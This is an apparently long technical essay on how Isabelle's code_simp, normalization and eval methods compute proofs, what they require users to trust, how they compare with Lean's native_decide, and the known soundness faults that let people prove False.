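The value command can use the same techniques as code_simp, normalization and eval, with the options value [simp], value [nbe] and value [code] respectively. With [simp], Isabelle derives a theorem in the kernel, but the command prints only the theorem's right side and discards the rest. With [code], the command uses the configurable translation from ML values to terms, which eval avoids. A mistake in this translation would show the user a wrong result but would not affect any proof.

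When `value` is used without brackets, Isabelle checks the term for free variables (Haftmann 2024, *HOL/Tools/value_command.ML*). If there are none, it runs ML code, and otherwise it uses normalization by evaluation. The March 2025 tutorial by Haftmann and colleagues still describes an older behaviour, in which Isabelle tries ML first and falls back on normalization by evaluation if that fails. The change history of Aehlig and Nipkow's test theory records the removal of this fallback.

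### Computations inside proof tools

Each use of eval generates a new program for the goal and calls the ML compiler. This overhead hardly matters for a single long calculation, but a proof tool that checks thousands of small conditions would spend much of its time on compilation. Developers of such tools can have Isabelle compile the necessary code once, when it loads the tool, and then run it on any number of terms. Haftmann and colleagues call the result a computation. It uses the code setup in force when Isabelle compiled it, so code equations that a user adds later do not change it.

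A computation needs a way from Isabelle terms to ML values. The tool author lists the constants that may occur in the input, such as +, × and some numbers, and Isabelle generates a function φ that follows two rules:

φ(C) = the compiled version of C, for every constant C on the list;

φ(t₁ t₂) = φ(t₁) applied to φ(t₂).

For the term 2 + 3, φ applies the compiled addition to the compiled 2 and 3, which gives 5. The input must not contain other constants, type variables or function abstractions (terms like λx. x + 1). Haftmann and colleagues say one could extend the scheme to abstractions, but this would add to the code that users have to trust.

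The answer is an ML value, and the tool author has to decide how to get a theorem from it. The construct computation_conv takes a function that maps the ML value and the original term to a theorem. The tutorial gives a divisibility tool as an example. Its computation returns true or false for a statement such as "7 divides 62437867527846782", and the tool author registers an oracle that asserts that the statement equals True or False accordingly.

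This oracle takes a truth value b and a statement P and, without checking anything, asserts P ≡ True if b is true. The computation passes the oracle only truth values it has calculated. But if other code could call it with b = true and the statement False, the oracle would assert False ≡ True, and every statement would become provable. Haftmann and colleagues therefore hide the oracle in a local block of ML code, where only the computation can use it. They also warn that each such oracle requires "explicit thinking" before one can consider it trustworthy.

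A tool that only has to confirm propositions can use computation_check, so its author does not need to write an oracle. Isabelle supplies one called holds, which asserts a proposition after the computation has returned Holds. This oracle is separate from holds_by_evaluation, which is declared in the same source file.

Isabelle can also use the result of a computation without an oracle. In another example from the tutorial, the program divides a large number by 7 and returns the quotient. Isabelle then uses the simplifier to check that the quotient times 7 is the original number, and derives the result of the division from a general theorem. The program's answer is only a hint, and the proof would fail if it were wrong.

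### Methods that evaluate under another name

Some proof methods run generated code although their names give no sign of it. They often work on goals with variables, which seems impossible after what we have said about eval. The trick is to turn the formula itself into data. Haftmann and colleagues define a datatype of formulas, with constructors such as And and Less, and a function interp that gives the meaning of such a formula for a list of values. Isabelle can then prove that

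x < y ∧ x < z

is equivalent to

interp (And (Less 1 2) (Less 1 0)) [z, x, y].

The numbers are positions in the list, counted from 0, so 1 stands for x and 2 for y. The variables x, y and z occur only in the list, so the formula with And and Less is a ground term. Suppose a user writes a function valid on such formulas and proves that interp f vs is true for every list vs whenever valid f = True. A program can then calculate valid f for any particular f, and if the result is True, the original statement follows from the theorem about valid. This technique is called reflection. The user proves the procedure correct once, and each later use only requires running the program.

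The method approximation proves inequalities between real numbers, such as bounds on values of the exponential function, by calculating with intervals. Hölzl (2010), who wrote the method, explained on the developers' mailing list in *Recent instabilities of HOL-Decision_Procs* that it uses reflection, with "the generated code as an oracle". In Hölzl's *HOL/Decision_Procs/approximation.ML*, the function reify_form still turns a goal into formula data. The change history of Isabelle's *Approximation*, the theory that provides the method, records a later reorganisation that separated the general material from the oracle.

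Isabelle's collection of decision procedures contains two more examples. The method cooper decides statements about integers that use addition, order and quantifiers, and mir does the same for a mixture of integers and reals. Both run code generated from procedures defined and proved correct in Isabelle, and each accepts the answers through its own oracle.

Other methods can call these in turn. The method real_asymp proves limits and other statements about the growth of real functions, and it may have to determine whether a constant is positive or negative. Eberl's theory *Real_Asymp_Approx* lets it call approximation for this. Eberl calls approximation a "sign oracle", meaning a procedure that determines signs for real_asymp. A constant as large as exp (exp 10000) could make approximation use enough time and memory to crash the whole prover, so the code first checks whether the claim is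 plausible. real_asymp calls approximation only if the user has imported Eberl's theory. A proof that consists only of "by real_asymp" may then depend on generated code, because approximation uses it.

Searching a proof text for the words eval and normalization will therefore miss some uses of evaluation, but Isabelle has commands that list the oracles a theorem depends on. The three methods differ as follows.

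| Method | How it computes | Goals it handles | Speed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code_simp | The simplifier rewrites with code equations in the kernel | Ground and symbolic | Slowest, like other simplification | None |
| normalization | ML functions run on symbolic values | Ground and partly symbolic | Fast | normalization_by_evaluation, and triv_of_class for some goals with unknown types |
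| eval | A Standard ML program runs on ordinary data | Ground only | Fastest | holds_by_evaluation |

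## What must be trusted when a proof uses them?

A proof by code_simp has the same trusted base as any other Isabelle proof, while normalization and eval each add to it in a different way.

### From the kernel outwards

Every Isabelle theorem depends on the kernel. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, call it "not clearly delineated" and count about 2,500 lines for the type of theorems alone, excluding the code for terms, types and unification (finding substitutions that make two terms equal). Their own formal definition of the logic takes about 300 lines. The kernel is longer partly because its developers optimised it for speed, for example by running several threads at once, which once led to a soundness flaw. Apart from the kernel, an ordinary proof depends only on the ML compiler, the runtime system that manages memory and supplies basic operations, the ML libraries and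 the operating system.

Both normalization and eval also require trusting the translation from code equations to the intermediate program. I said earlier that this translation turns each theorem into a line of the program, but there is an exception.

It concerns types with an invariant, which is a condition that all values of the type satisfy. Haftmann and colleagues use the example of lists without duplicates. A function Dlist turns an ordinary list into a value of this type, and list_of_dlist turns the value back into an ordinary list. The user proves that

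Dlist (list_of_dlist d) = d

for every value d of the type. But the generated program contains a line for the opposite direction:

list_of_dlist (Dlist xs) = xs.

This line of the program is not a theorem, because in the logic it holds only if xs has no duplicates. For the list [1, 1], the program would return [1, 1], which list_of_dlist can never return in the logic.

The line does no harm as long as the program never applies Dlist to a list with duplicates. To ensure this, the generator requires a special form of equation for operations on the type. For insertion, the user proves

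list_of_dlist (Dlist.insert x d) = List.insert x (list_of_dlist d).

The left side has no duplicates, so the right side has none either, and the program can safely apply Dlist to it. The program's correctness therefore depends partly on an argument about which values a program can build. code_simp doesn't need this argument, because it rewrites with the equations as the user proved them.

Normalization also requires trusting its own compiler and the code that reads the result back as a term and restores its types. Haftmann and colleagues call the amount of code to trust "considerable".

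The eval method hardly needs to read anything back, because the only answer it accepts is Holds. But you must also trust the serialiser, the adaptations and any ML code that the adaptations refer to. If the setup implements numbers with ML's built-in integers, that code includes the library for arbitrary-precision integer arithmetic.

| Layer | Ordinary proof or code_simp | normalization | eval |
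|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ML compiler, runtime system and operating system | Yes, to run the kernel | Yes, also to run the compiled equations | Yes, also to run the generated program |
| Translation to the intermediate program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Production of ML code | No | Its own compiler | Serialiser |
| Adaptations and handwritten ML code | No | No | Yes |
| Reading back the result | No | Yes, including types | Only the value Holds |
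| Arithmetic library for large integers | No | No | If the setup uses built-in integers |

Haftmann and colleagues list code_simp, normalization and eval from most to least trustworthy. Normalization and eval are clearly less trustworthy than code_simp, but their order is less obvious because each depends on code that the other doesn't use. Of the two, only eval can be affected by a wrong adaptation, and only normalization by a mistake in reading back a complicated term. A user who proves the same ground goal with both would probably notice either kind of mistake, but not a mistake in the translation they share.

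### Isabelle already trusts an ML compiler

The kernel is an ML program, and the compiler that compiled it also compiles the programs for eval. If that compiler is unreliable, ordinary Isabelle proofs are already in doubt. So eval arguably adds little to what users already trust. The assumptions Schmalz lists for ordinary Isabelle proofs support this view.

Eval brings in no new compiler, but it still requires more trust in the existing one, because a compiler can translate one program correctly and another incorrectly. The kernel is a fixed program that people run every day, so if the compiler translated it wrongly, valid proofs would probably start to fail and somebody would investigate. With eval, the compiler gets a new program for each goal, and that program may run only once.

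The two programs also use different parts of the runtime system. Isabelle numbers the bound variables in its terms, but these numbers are small, so a bug in multiplying thousand-digit integers would hardly affect the kernel. The same bug could make eval accept a false product. A single wrong truth value is enough for eval to accept a false statement, whereas the kernel would have to accept an invalid inference to produce a false theorem.

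The bigger problem is that the argument covers only the compiler. If a user had typed `orelse` instead of `andalso` in an adaptation, even a perfect compiler would compile the mistake. The translation and the serialiser also run before the compiler gets the program. The kernel has no corresponding step because its developers wrote it directly in ML.

A user who doesn't want to rely on the kernel can recheck a proof with the separate checker by Nipkow and Roßkopf, but this still relies on the code generator, which they used to turn the checker into Standard ML. They list code generation among the things one has to trust, together with about 150 lines of handwritten ML that connect the checker to Isabelle.

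A user of the proof checker relies on the code generator for one fixed program, which others can inspect and test, whereas a user of eval relies on it for whatever program the next goal requires, under whatever code setup is in force. The checker can't check eval proofs, because it rejects any proof that uses an oracle.

### A setup that any imported theory can change

For eval, Isabelle compiles programs to a target language called Eval. Eval inherits its setup from Standard ML and, for convenience, also uses parts of Isabelle's own runtime environment. Haftmann and colleagues warn that soundness "depends crucially" on the code setup. Because Eval inherits the Standard ML setup, an adaptation made there can affect proofs, even if it was meant only for exported software.

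Suppose someone writing a theory A wants exported programs to run faster, and declares that Isabelle should print the remainder operation on the type integer as ML's function rem. In Isabelle, −7 mod 2 is 1, but rem returns −1 because its result takes the sign of the first number. A second theory, B, which imports A for an unrelated lemma, can then prove the false statement −7 mod 2 = −1 by eval. Nothing else in B is suspicious, the definition of mod is unchanged, and every code equation is a theorem, so someone looking for the mistake would have to find the one-line declaration in A.

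Imported theories can also spoil ordinary proofs by stating a false axiom, but an axiom is a formula of the logic, so a reader can at least see what it claims. An adaptation is ML text with no meaning in the logic. According to Haftmann and colleagues, adaptations cannot be checked statically, which makes it "easy to produce garbage", and users have to get them right separately for each target language.

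Most code setup is not like this. *Complex Bounded Operators in Isabelle/HOL* (Unruh and Rodríguez Caballero, 2026) describes a library for the mathematics behind quantum programs. The library's code setup represents operators on finite-dimensional spaces by matrices and builds on the setup of an older matrix library. With it, eval can prove, for example, that the line through (1, 0) lies in the space spanned by (1, 1) and (0, 1). This one-word proof runs a version of the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which constructs perpendicular vectors.

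The theory that contains their setup is 550 lines long, and users of the library get all of it with one import. Its length is a poor measure of how much must be trusted, because a single unproved adaptation is a greater risk than hundreds of lines of proved equations. Unruh and Rodríguez Caballero make the same distinction, but add in a footnote that code generation uses "a much larger trusted core than the normal reasoning in Isabelle", and that commands such as code_printing can still make it produce incorrect code.

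A proof tool that uses a precompiled computation is less risky because later theories cannot change the compiled code, but its users must still trust the code generator.

### Is the code generator part of the kernel?

Paulson and colleagues write that "Isabelle's code generator is part of the trusted kernel". They clearly use "kernel" to mean everything whose faults could lead to a false theorem, which I have called the trusted base. The code generator is not part of the kernel as I use the word, since it doesn't apply rules of inference.

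The first code generator compiled inductive predicates, which are relations defined by rules, directly into ML. Developers later had Isabelle translate these predicates into recursive functions inside the logic and prove the two equivalent, so users no longer have to trust the translation. Paulson and colleagues describe this as moving code generation for inductive predicates "out of the kernel".

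Haftmann and colleagues describe "a layered stack of code to be trusted", rather than a kernel, and include the user's own setup in it. This seems to me the best short description of eval, because it includes the one layer that differs from user to user. It also agrees with Unruh and Rodríguez Caballero's phrase "much larger trusted core".

Paulson, however, does not count a fault in this layer as a kernel bug. He also co-wrote the sentence that puts the code generator in the trusted kernel, so I think the disagreement is mostly about words. Under a narrow definition of kernel, he is right that the kernel worked correctly, since someone registered an oracle and the kernel recorded its use. Under a broad definition, the system has accepted a false theorem because of the code generator. Nobody in this discussion denies that such a fault can produce a false theorem.

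People may still disagree about how much it matters. In the thread that Schmalz started in 2012, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover, but had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. This gives a person writing proofs good reason to worry about definitions first. It is less reassuring if a program produces the proofs and nobody reads them, since Paulson's experience was of people who had no interest in proving something false.

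### The same shortcut in Lean

Lean's native_decide tactic (Lean calls proof methods tactics) is closely related to eval. It proves a statement by compiling and running a procedure that decides whether the statement is true. People have looked for proofs of false statements much more publicly with native_decide than with eval, so it is useful to know how similar the two are.

In both Isabelle and Lean, the input must be ground, and evaluation proves the goal only if the result is true. According to Lean's documentation, the function behind native_decide compiles and runs a Boolean expression, checks that the result is true, and then adds an axiom asserting that the expression equals true.

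Isabelle compiles code equations, which are theorems. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and it compiles the definitions that users write. Voss (2025), in *Trusting native_decide*, asked what it would take to trust the result rigorously. Mario Carneiro, who develops another checker for Lean, replied that Lean produces a function's logical and compiled forms separately, from an earlier version that it doesn't store. Someone who has only the finished files therefore lacks information needed to verify that the two forms agree. In Isabelle, a user can at least print the theorems behind the program.

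Both systems let users replace a slow function with a faster one, with or without a proof. In Lean, the attribute csimp requires a proof that the two functions are equal, which corresponds to proving a new code equation in Isabelle. Lean's developers recently used csimp to speed up the test of statements about all numbers below some bound, which had taken quadratic time and could overflow the stack. The attributes implemented_by and extern require no proof and correspond to Isabelle's adaptations. According to Lean's reference manual, anyone who uses native_decide in general proofs has to trust that every such replacement in the libraries is equivalent to the original.

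Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that users were trusting not just the compiler but "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", so he considered the mark that native_decide leaves on a theorem useful only for checking that it was absent. Henrik Böving disagreed in the case of bv_decide, a tactic for statements about fixed-length strings of bits. Its program uses only replacements from Lean's core library, which people can review. Eval and a precompiled computation differ in the same way in Isabelle, and Lean's manual now makes the same distinction between general and specific uses.

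Carneiro answered with an example of a replacement that relied on an invalid proof and applied only within one section of a file. Afterwards, a false theorem appeared to come from bv_decide, and none of the usual ways of inspecting the theorem revealed the replacement.

Lean has since changed how it marks these theorems. Up to Lean 4.28, a theorem proved by native_decide depended on two general axioms, including Lean.trustCompiler, and the kernel itself called the compiled code when checking the proof. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that the tactic would instead run the computation and add a separate axiom for each result. Each axiom's name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and a user can jump from it to where the tactic ran.

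In Isabelle, every proof by eval depends on the same oracle, holds_by_evaluation. Lean's new axioms are more informative, because they distinguish one computation from another. But a reader still can't tell from a Lean axiom which replacement functions the program used, or from Isabelle's oracle which adaptations applied.

### Proofs of False

In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Rute (May 2025) asked for ways to use `native_decide` to prove False, from which every other statement follows. He knew that users could do this by adding their own axioms or replacement functions, and was mainly interested in ways that needed neither.

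Some of the faults in the replies were mismatches between functions in Lean's own library and their compiled replacements. One example exploited a separate soundness problem and did not need native_decide. The most persistent faults involved functions for input and output. In the logic, these are ordinary functions, so the same input always gives the same output. When the compiled program runs, the output can depend on the state of the machine, so a program can detect a difference that doesn't exist in the logic.

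In July 2025, Rute tried one of these proofs on a new version of Lean and thought the developers had fixed the bug. Robin Arnez corrected him, explaining that the compiler had only become better at simplifying that particular program and that a variant still worked. A developer was then preparing a real fix and also wanted to go through all the known bugs, starting with those people were likely to encounter when using reinforcement learning with Lean's mathematical library.

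Rute considered wrong replacement functions the most likely problem in practice, and added that the developers repair these as soon as someone finds them. A later case supports his view. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* how to prove the theorem in a few lines, using a fault it had found in a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, native_decide proved that it was not, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction.

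The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits stress that the kernel was not at fault. The theorem also depended on one of the new axioms, so a reader who listed its axioms would have been warned.

I think the string example best shows how much must be trusted. The two versions of the function presumably agree on every string and position that anyone would normally use, but trusting native_decide requires them to agree on all inputs. The same is required of every other replacement function that a program might use. Ordinary testing will miss some mismatches, and a person or program searching for them needs to find only one. Trail of Bits found the string mismatch while trying out an AI model for code review.

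### How far the comparison goes

Isabelle's adaptations carry the same kind of risk, as strings again show. Isabelle/HOL has a type of strings that the code generator maps to the strings of the target language. Some programming languages define a string as a sequence of bytes, others as a sequence of Unicode characters. Haftmann and colleagues therefore restrict the type to ASCII, a set of 128 basic characters that are the same in all these languages. When a program converts a string to a list of character codes, it checks that every character is ASCII. The people who wrote the adaptation had to think of this check themselves, because the logic would not have revealed that it was missing.

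Lean's faults with input and output apply less readily to Isabelle. Isabelle's generator normally uses only the part of ML that has no side effects, so a generated program cannot observe the state of the machine. An adaptation could make this possible, since adaptations are partly meant to give access to features of the target language that have no counterpart in the logic. But a user would have to write such an adaptation or import a theory that contains one, whereas Lean already provided the functions.

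This makes Isabelle's default setup look safer to me, though I wouldn't put much weight on the number of known false proofs. Lean has more unproved replacements that could be wrong, but it also has more people looking for mistakes, and faults that nobody has looked for aren't counted. Isabelle's eval still shares one risk with Lean that the shared-compiler argument leaves out, which is that a single wrong replacement can lead to a false proof even when the compiler works correctly.

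The slower alternatives also differ in what they require users to trust. Lean can evaluate a statement inside its kernel, but the kernel calculates with natural numbers using GMP, an external library for large-integer arithmetic, so a user who avoids native_decide still trusts that library. In the discussion that Voss started, Carneiro said that the kernel's list of built-in operations had kept growing and that this had introduced two soundness bugs. With code_simp, Isabelle's kernel checks every rewriting step, even when adding two numbers.

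## Have these methods ever proved something false?

Someone proved False with normalization in February 2025, as Paulson reported in his January 2026 blog post *Broken proofs and broken provers*. On 4 April 2025, Haftmann (2025) changed how normalization stores constants, in a commit called *represent constants with explicit typargs to avoid false positives for equality approximations*. This commit very probably fixed the fault behind the February proof. Haftmann doesn't mention that proof there, but the fault he removed allows exactly such a proof, and the dates fit.

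### How two different numbers came out equal

Haftmann's example of a false positive is card UNIV = card UNIV. Here UNIV is the set of all values of a type, and card counts the elements of a set, so card UNIV is the size of a type. Isabelle's library also has the notation CARD('t) for it, which shows the type. The short form hides the type, and two occurrences can have different ones:

```
lemma "card (UNIV :: bool set) = card (UNIV :: unit set)"
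```

The type bool has two values and the type unit has one, so this lemma amounts to 2 = 1. It is still well-typed because both sides are natural numbers.

Suppose that the code equations in force don't tell the program how to count the values of these types. Both calls of card then get stuck, and normalization keeps them as data, as it does when fib is applied to a variable. Before April 2025, a stuck call consisted of a number for the constant and a list of arguments. In simplified form, with a name in place of the number, each side of the lemma became

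```
Const (card, [Const (UNIV, [])])
```

and the two types had disappeared.

The program next checked whether the two sides were equal. It could use the equation x = x ⟷ True, which applies if a test named same returns true for the two values. Both sides had card on the outside and UNIV inside, so the test returned true and the lemma reduced to True. The kernel would never apply x = x here, because the two calls of card are different terms in the logic.

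Reading the result back could not reveal the mistake, because the result was the constant True, which has no types to restore. If the program had returned card UNIV by itself, Isabelle would have had to restore its type, found the type undetermined and reported an error. Instead, the oracle asserted that the lemma equals True. An ordinary proof shows that the lemma is false, and the two results together prove False. The February proof may have used other constants, since any stuck call works if its value depends on a type that its result doesn't show.

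Since the repair, each constant carries the types at which the program uses it:

```
Const ((card, [bool]), [Const ((UNIV, [bool]), [])])
Const ((card, [unit]), [Const ((UNIV, [unit]), [])])
```

The test `same` now compares the types too, so it distinguishes these two values. To make the types available, every compiled function takes a list of types as an extra argument. Isabelle also uses these types when it reads a result back, whereas previously it gave each constant its most general type and left the rest to type inference. Pattern matching still ignores the types, which is harmless because a code equation holds at every type it covers.

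As the commit's title suggests, same is only an approximation to equality. If it fails to recognise equal values, as it does with closures, a proof is left unfinished, but if it treats different values as equal, normalization can prove something false. With the repair, Haftmann added a test in which normalization proves an equation between 8-bit words. Words are numbers of a fixed length, and the length is part of the type, so the test fails if types get lost. But the equation is true (both sides are 127), so the test only checks that normalization can still prove it, and doesn't check that the false lemma about card can no longer be proved.

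The other two methods don't have this fault. With code_simp, the kernel matches terms together with their types. With eval, a call without a matching equation raises an exception, so the ML program has no stuck calls to compare.

### A correctness proof that left out types

Normalization already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. In *Normalization by Evaluation* (current version March 2025), Aehlig and Nipkow (2025) formalise normalization "as implemented in Isabelle" and prove in Isabelle that if evaluation succeeds, the result is equivalent to the input and cannot be reduced further.

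The proof is correct, but it models a simpler language than Isabelle's, in which a constant has a name and no type. Two occurrences of card UNIV are then the same term, so a program can correctly treat them as equal. In higher-order logic, one name can stand for different things at different types, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The implementation has differed from its description in other ways. The published algorithm delays evaluating the branches of a case distinction until it has determined which one is needed. Lochbihler found a function for which the implementation didn't do this, and evaluation ran forever when the argument was a variable, though the fault didn't prove anything false.

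An older mailing-list thread may contain an early symptom of the lost types, though nobody in the thread derived anything false from it. Lochbihler applied normalization to the statement 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 about 4-bit words. The goal had contained no type variables, but afterwards every word constant had a different one, as if each might belong to words of a different length. Other methods such as simp then had trouble with the goal. Haftmann replied that normalization itself doesn't allow such variables in its results, and blamed the postprocessor, which tidies up the result. He suspected "hidden polymorphism", meaning a type that occurs inside a term but not in the type of the whole term. The lemma about card has the same feature, which suggests a connection, but if Haftmann's diagnosis was right, this was a different fault in a nearby piece of code.

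### Which releases contain it?

Isabelle's website dates Isabelle2025 to March 2025, before the repair, so that release contains the fault. The first release without it is Isabelle2025-1, which came out on 17 December, according to *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (2025). For more than eight months, only users of the development version had the repair. Earlier releases very likely contain the fault too, since Haftmann replaced an established representation rather than undoing a recent mistake, but the commit doesn't show how far back the fault goes.

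Isabelle2025-1 had a bug outside the evaluation methods that let unproved statements pass. Isabelle's sorry command accepts a goal without proof so that users can come back to it later. The command-line tool isabelle build, which checks whole collections of theories, is supposed to reject sorry. Makarius (2026), who manages Isabelle's releases, announced in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that the tool had stopped doing so. Because of a confusion between two options, it treated its input as if a user were typing it interactively, where sorry is allowed, so it would have accepted a theory that stated False and "proved" it with sorry.

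Developers withdrew the release within five weeks, and Isabelle2025-2, the first release with neither fault, replaced it in January 2026. No release had needed replacing like this since 2013. The sorry fault was much easier to exploit than the other, since it took one word and no knowledge of how Isabelle represents constants.

*All posts by Makarius* (Makarius, 2026) lists small improvements of "kernel integrity" among the changes in one Isabelle2026 release candidate. The next candidate has a patch for the ML system, concerning garbage collection (the automatic reuse of memory) and code generation. Makarius doesn't explain in either entry whether the old behaviour could have led to a false theorem, so it would be wrong to count these changes as fixes for soundness flaws.

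### A shift that rounded the wrong way

While Isabelle2025-1 was in preparation, a user found a fault that could have affected eval. Matichuk (2025) reported in *Incorrect result from signed right-shift when using Code_Target_Numeral* that the value command had printed a wrong number. The input was the 32-bit word 80000010 in hexadecimal, which is −2,147,483,632 when read as a signed number. Shifting it right by five places divides it by 32 and rounds down. The exact quotient is −67,108,863.5, so the answer should be −67,108,864. Isabelle printed the word for −67,108,863, which is the quotient rounded towards zero.

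The answer was correct when Matichuk left out the theory Code_Target_Numeral, which makes generated programs use ML's built-in integers. Matichuk traced the mistake to Poly/ML, the ML system that Isabelle runs on. A recent version of Poly/ML had a faulty shift operation for large integers.

The value command doesn't prove theorems, but eval runs code on the same Poly/ML with the same adaptations, so in that release candidate it would presumably have proved the equation with the wrong answer. A user could then have proved the right answer with code_simp and derived False from the two. Makarius (2025) called the report "very relevant" for the coming release and considered going back to the previous version of Poly/ML. The developers shipped a corrected version instead, so the final release doesn't have the fault.

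So there is a real risk that a fault in large-integer arithmetic could affect evaluated code without affecting the kernel, which presumably has little reason to shift large negative integers.

Haftmann (2025) found it interesting that nobody had discovered the fault earlier, since the Native_Word library has many tests of generated code for words. He then saw that the tests had missed it because they cover words built into the target language, while Matichuk's example used Isabelle's general word type, which the generated program implements with integers. Haftmann added a test for this case.

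### Setups that the logic did not justify

In two older cases, code setup made generated programs compute something different from what the logic specifies. The first involved Isabelle's old code generator and wfrec, an operator for defining recursive functions. wfrec takes a relation R and a description F of the function's body. R must be well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending chains, and the function may call itself only on arguments that are smaller under R. In the logic, any other recursive call has the value undefined, an unspecified element of its type.

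The old setup dropped R and ran the recursion without it. Suppose R is the empty relation, under which no number is smaller than any other. Let f return 0 at 0 and call itself on n − 1 otherwise, and let g do the same except that it returns 1 at 0. In the logic, f 1 and g 1 both equal undefined, because R doesn't allow the step from 1 to 0. Without R, the program computes f 1 = 0 and g 1 = 1. If an oracle accepts both results, then 0 = undefined = 1.

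Krauss (2011), in *consts_code wfrec*, attached a theory with an inconsistency of this kind, which he had shown to several people in 2007. The setup for wfrec violated partial correctness, which the evaluation oracle relies on. By 2011 the main library no longer contained the declaration, but MicroJava, a formal model of part of Java, had its own copy, marked "FIXME!". MicroJava's results were safe because it never used the evaluation oracle. The new generator cannot express such a declaration, but Krauss calls this a coincidence, because the generator merely lacks the notation for dropping an argument.

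The second case was deliberate. In November 2011, Isabelle's developers discussed a setup by Hölzl that involved floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers computers usually use to approximate the reals. In the usual format, 1/10 + 2/10 comes out slightly larger than 3/10, so a program that compares real numbers this way would let eval prove that the two are unequal.

Hölzl knew that the setup was unsound and wanted to require users to switch on a special option first, as a reminder that it contained "something dirty". This requirement broke Isabelle's automatic tests, which run without the option. Krauss (2011), in the thread *Float*, asked whether one could add such a setup so that it "does not infect the evaluation oracle by default". This takes some care, because the evaluation target inherits the Standard ML setup.

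Approximate numbers are reasonable in exported software, where a user who asks for a real number usually wants a decimal answer quickly. They become a soundness flaw only when an oracle turns the program's answer into a theorem.

### A fault in exported Haskell

Some mistakes in the code generator cannot reach a theorem. In a post to the Isabelle mailing list, Thiemann described one that affected Haskell. In his example, foo x y is undefined if x is true and equals y otherwise. Isabelle's simplifier proves foo True True = foo True False, because both sides are undefined, but the exported Haskell program evaluated the equation to False.

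The generator had translated the case distinction into a Haskell definition that matches x against the pattern False and then returns y. Haskell is lazy and performs such a match only when the value of a variable in the pattern is needed. This pattern has no variables, so Haskell never checked x. foo returned its second argument, and the program then compared True with False.

This breaks partial correctness, since the program finished with a value that the logic refutes. Eval could not prove a false theorem this way, because it uses Standard ML, which performs the match immediately and raises an exception. Eval treats that exception as "no answer". The exported Scala program also stopped with an error, as it should.

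Haftmann found that the fault affected every case distinction with a single clause, and announced a repair for the next release. Thiemann tested the patch on CeTA, a large program exported from Isabelle. This kind of fault is serious for users of such programs even though it affects no theorem. They run the exported code because it has been proved correct, and the translation can lose the property they care about.

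### Faults that reach every proof

Avoiding normalization and eval protects a user from everything above except the sorry fault. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the kernel or in how Isabelle checks definitions. In the thread that Schmalz started in 2012, Mark Adams, the author of the prover HOL Zero, wrote that perhaps every HOL system had at some stage had trouble with tricky operations such as substitution.

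The best-known fault in Isabelle involves definitions. Isabelle adds each definition to the logic as an axiom, so it must first check that the definition cannot cause a contradiction. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that the check missed some circular definitions, in which a constant and a type depend on each other. Suppose a user declares a truth value c without defining it, defines a type T that contains exactly the values True and c, and then defines c to mean "T has more than one element". If c is true, T contains only True, so it has one element and c is false. If c is false, T contains True and False, so it has two elements and c is true.

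In a later argument over whether this was a kernel flaw, Kubota quotes Nipkow's view that it "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing". It was worse than the normalization fault in one respect, because it allowed a contradiction without any oracle, and code_simp would have been no safer than any other method. But someone had to write a very odd pair of definitions, which a reader could see in the theory. Later releases reject such cycles.

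### How much does a short list show?

Apart from the floating-point setup, whose unsoundness was known and intended, there are few known cases in which evaluation did or could have produced a false theorem: wfrec in the old generator, the types in normalization, and the shift in a release candidate. This short list does not by itself show that the methods are very reliable, because the number of known faults depends on both how many exist and how hard people have searched. Ten faults with a one-in-five chance of discovery each would lead to a list of about two, as would two faults that are certain to be found.

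Ordinary use is also unlikely to reveal faults of this sort. Users of eval normally state the answer they believe to be correct. If the program gets it wrong, the proof fails, and the user may find another method or report a bug. A false theorem appears only if someone states the exact false equation that the faulty program confirms, and honest users have little reason to check, for example, whether bool and unit have the same number of values. Matichuk noticed the shift because the value command printed an answer without his having to state one first.

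People can also know of a fault without recording it publicly. Several people had seen Krauss's inconsistency four years before he explained it on the mailing list. In the 2012 thread, half a year after that message, Adams asked developers to publish every soundness-related fault they found. He paid $100 for each new one in HOL Zero and listed them all on a website, including those he had found himself. He expected that companies would one day pay contractors for proofs and that some contractors would exploit such faults. Makarius answered that some of the weaknesses on Adams's list would be easy to address in Isabelle if they mattered in practice, but that there were more important things to do.

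Communities also differ in how they feel about publicizing logical failures. In the debate about the circular definitions, Makarius remarked that users of Coq, another proof assistant, routinely discussed genuine breakdowns of its logic "without much excitement". A longer list of failures for one system may only mean that its users record more of them.

Lean is the clearest example of what a determined search can find. Users have openly collected proofs of False that use native_decide, and bugs have also been found in the kernel. The release note for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) describes a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program to prove anything, and credits its discovery to Patrick Hulin "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol". Another kernel bug, which was behind the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, required a further release in the same month. Lean's kernel had already been in heavy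 use for years. Isabelle's normalization and eval depend on more code than a kernel does, and there is no sign that anyone has searched that code with similar effort, so the short list of known faults is weak evidence that few remain.

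## Can a reader see that a theorem rests on them?

Every Isabelle theorem carries a record of the oracles it depends on, and one command prints this record. The record includes the oracles' names but not the code setup they relied on. Until 2020, some oracles could be missing from it.

### How the mark travels

An Isabelle theorem contains a derivation as well as its statement. The derivation holds a list of oracles, links to earlier theorems and, if the user has asked for it, a full proof term. Whenever an oracle produces a theorem, the kernel itself adds the oracle's name to the list, so the programmer who writes the oracle cannot leave it out. The present form of this tagging dates from Isabelle's *simplified oracle interface* (2008).

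Inference rules pass the tags on. If a rule derives B from the theorems "A implies B" and "A", the oracle list for B is the union of the lists for those two theorems. In Paulson and Makarius's kernel source, this happens whether or not full proof recording is on.

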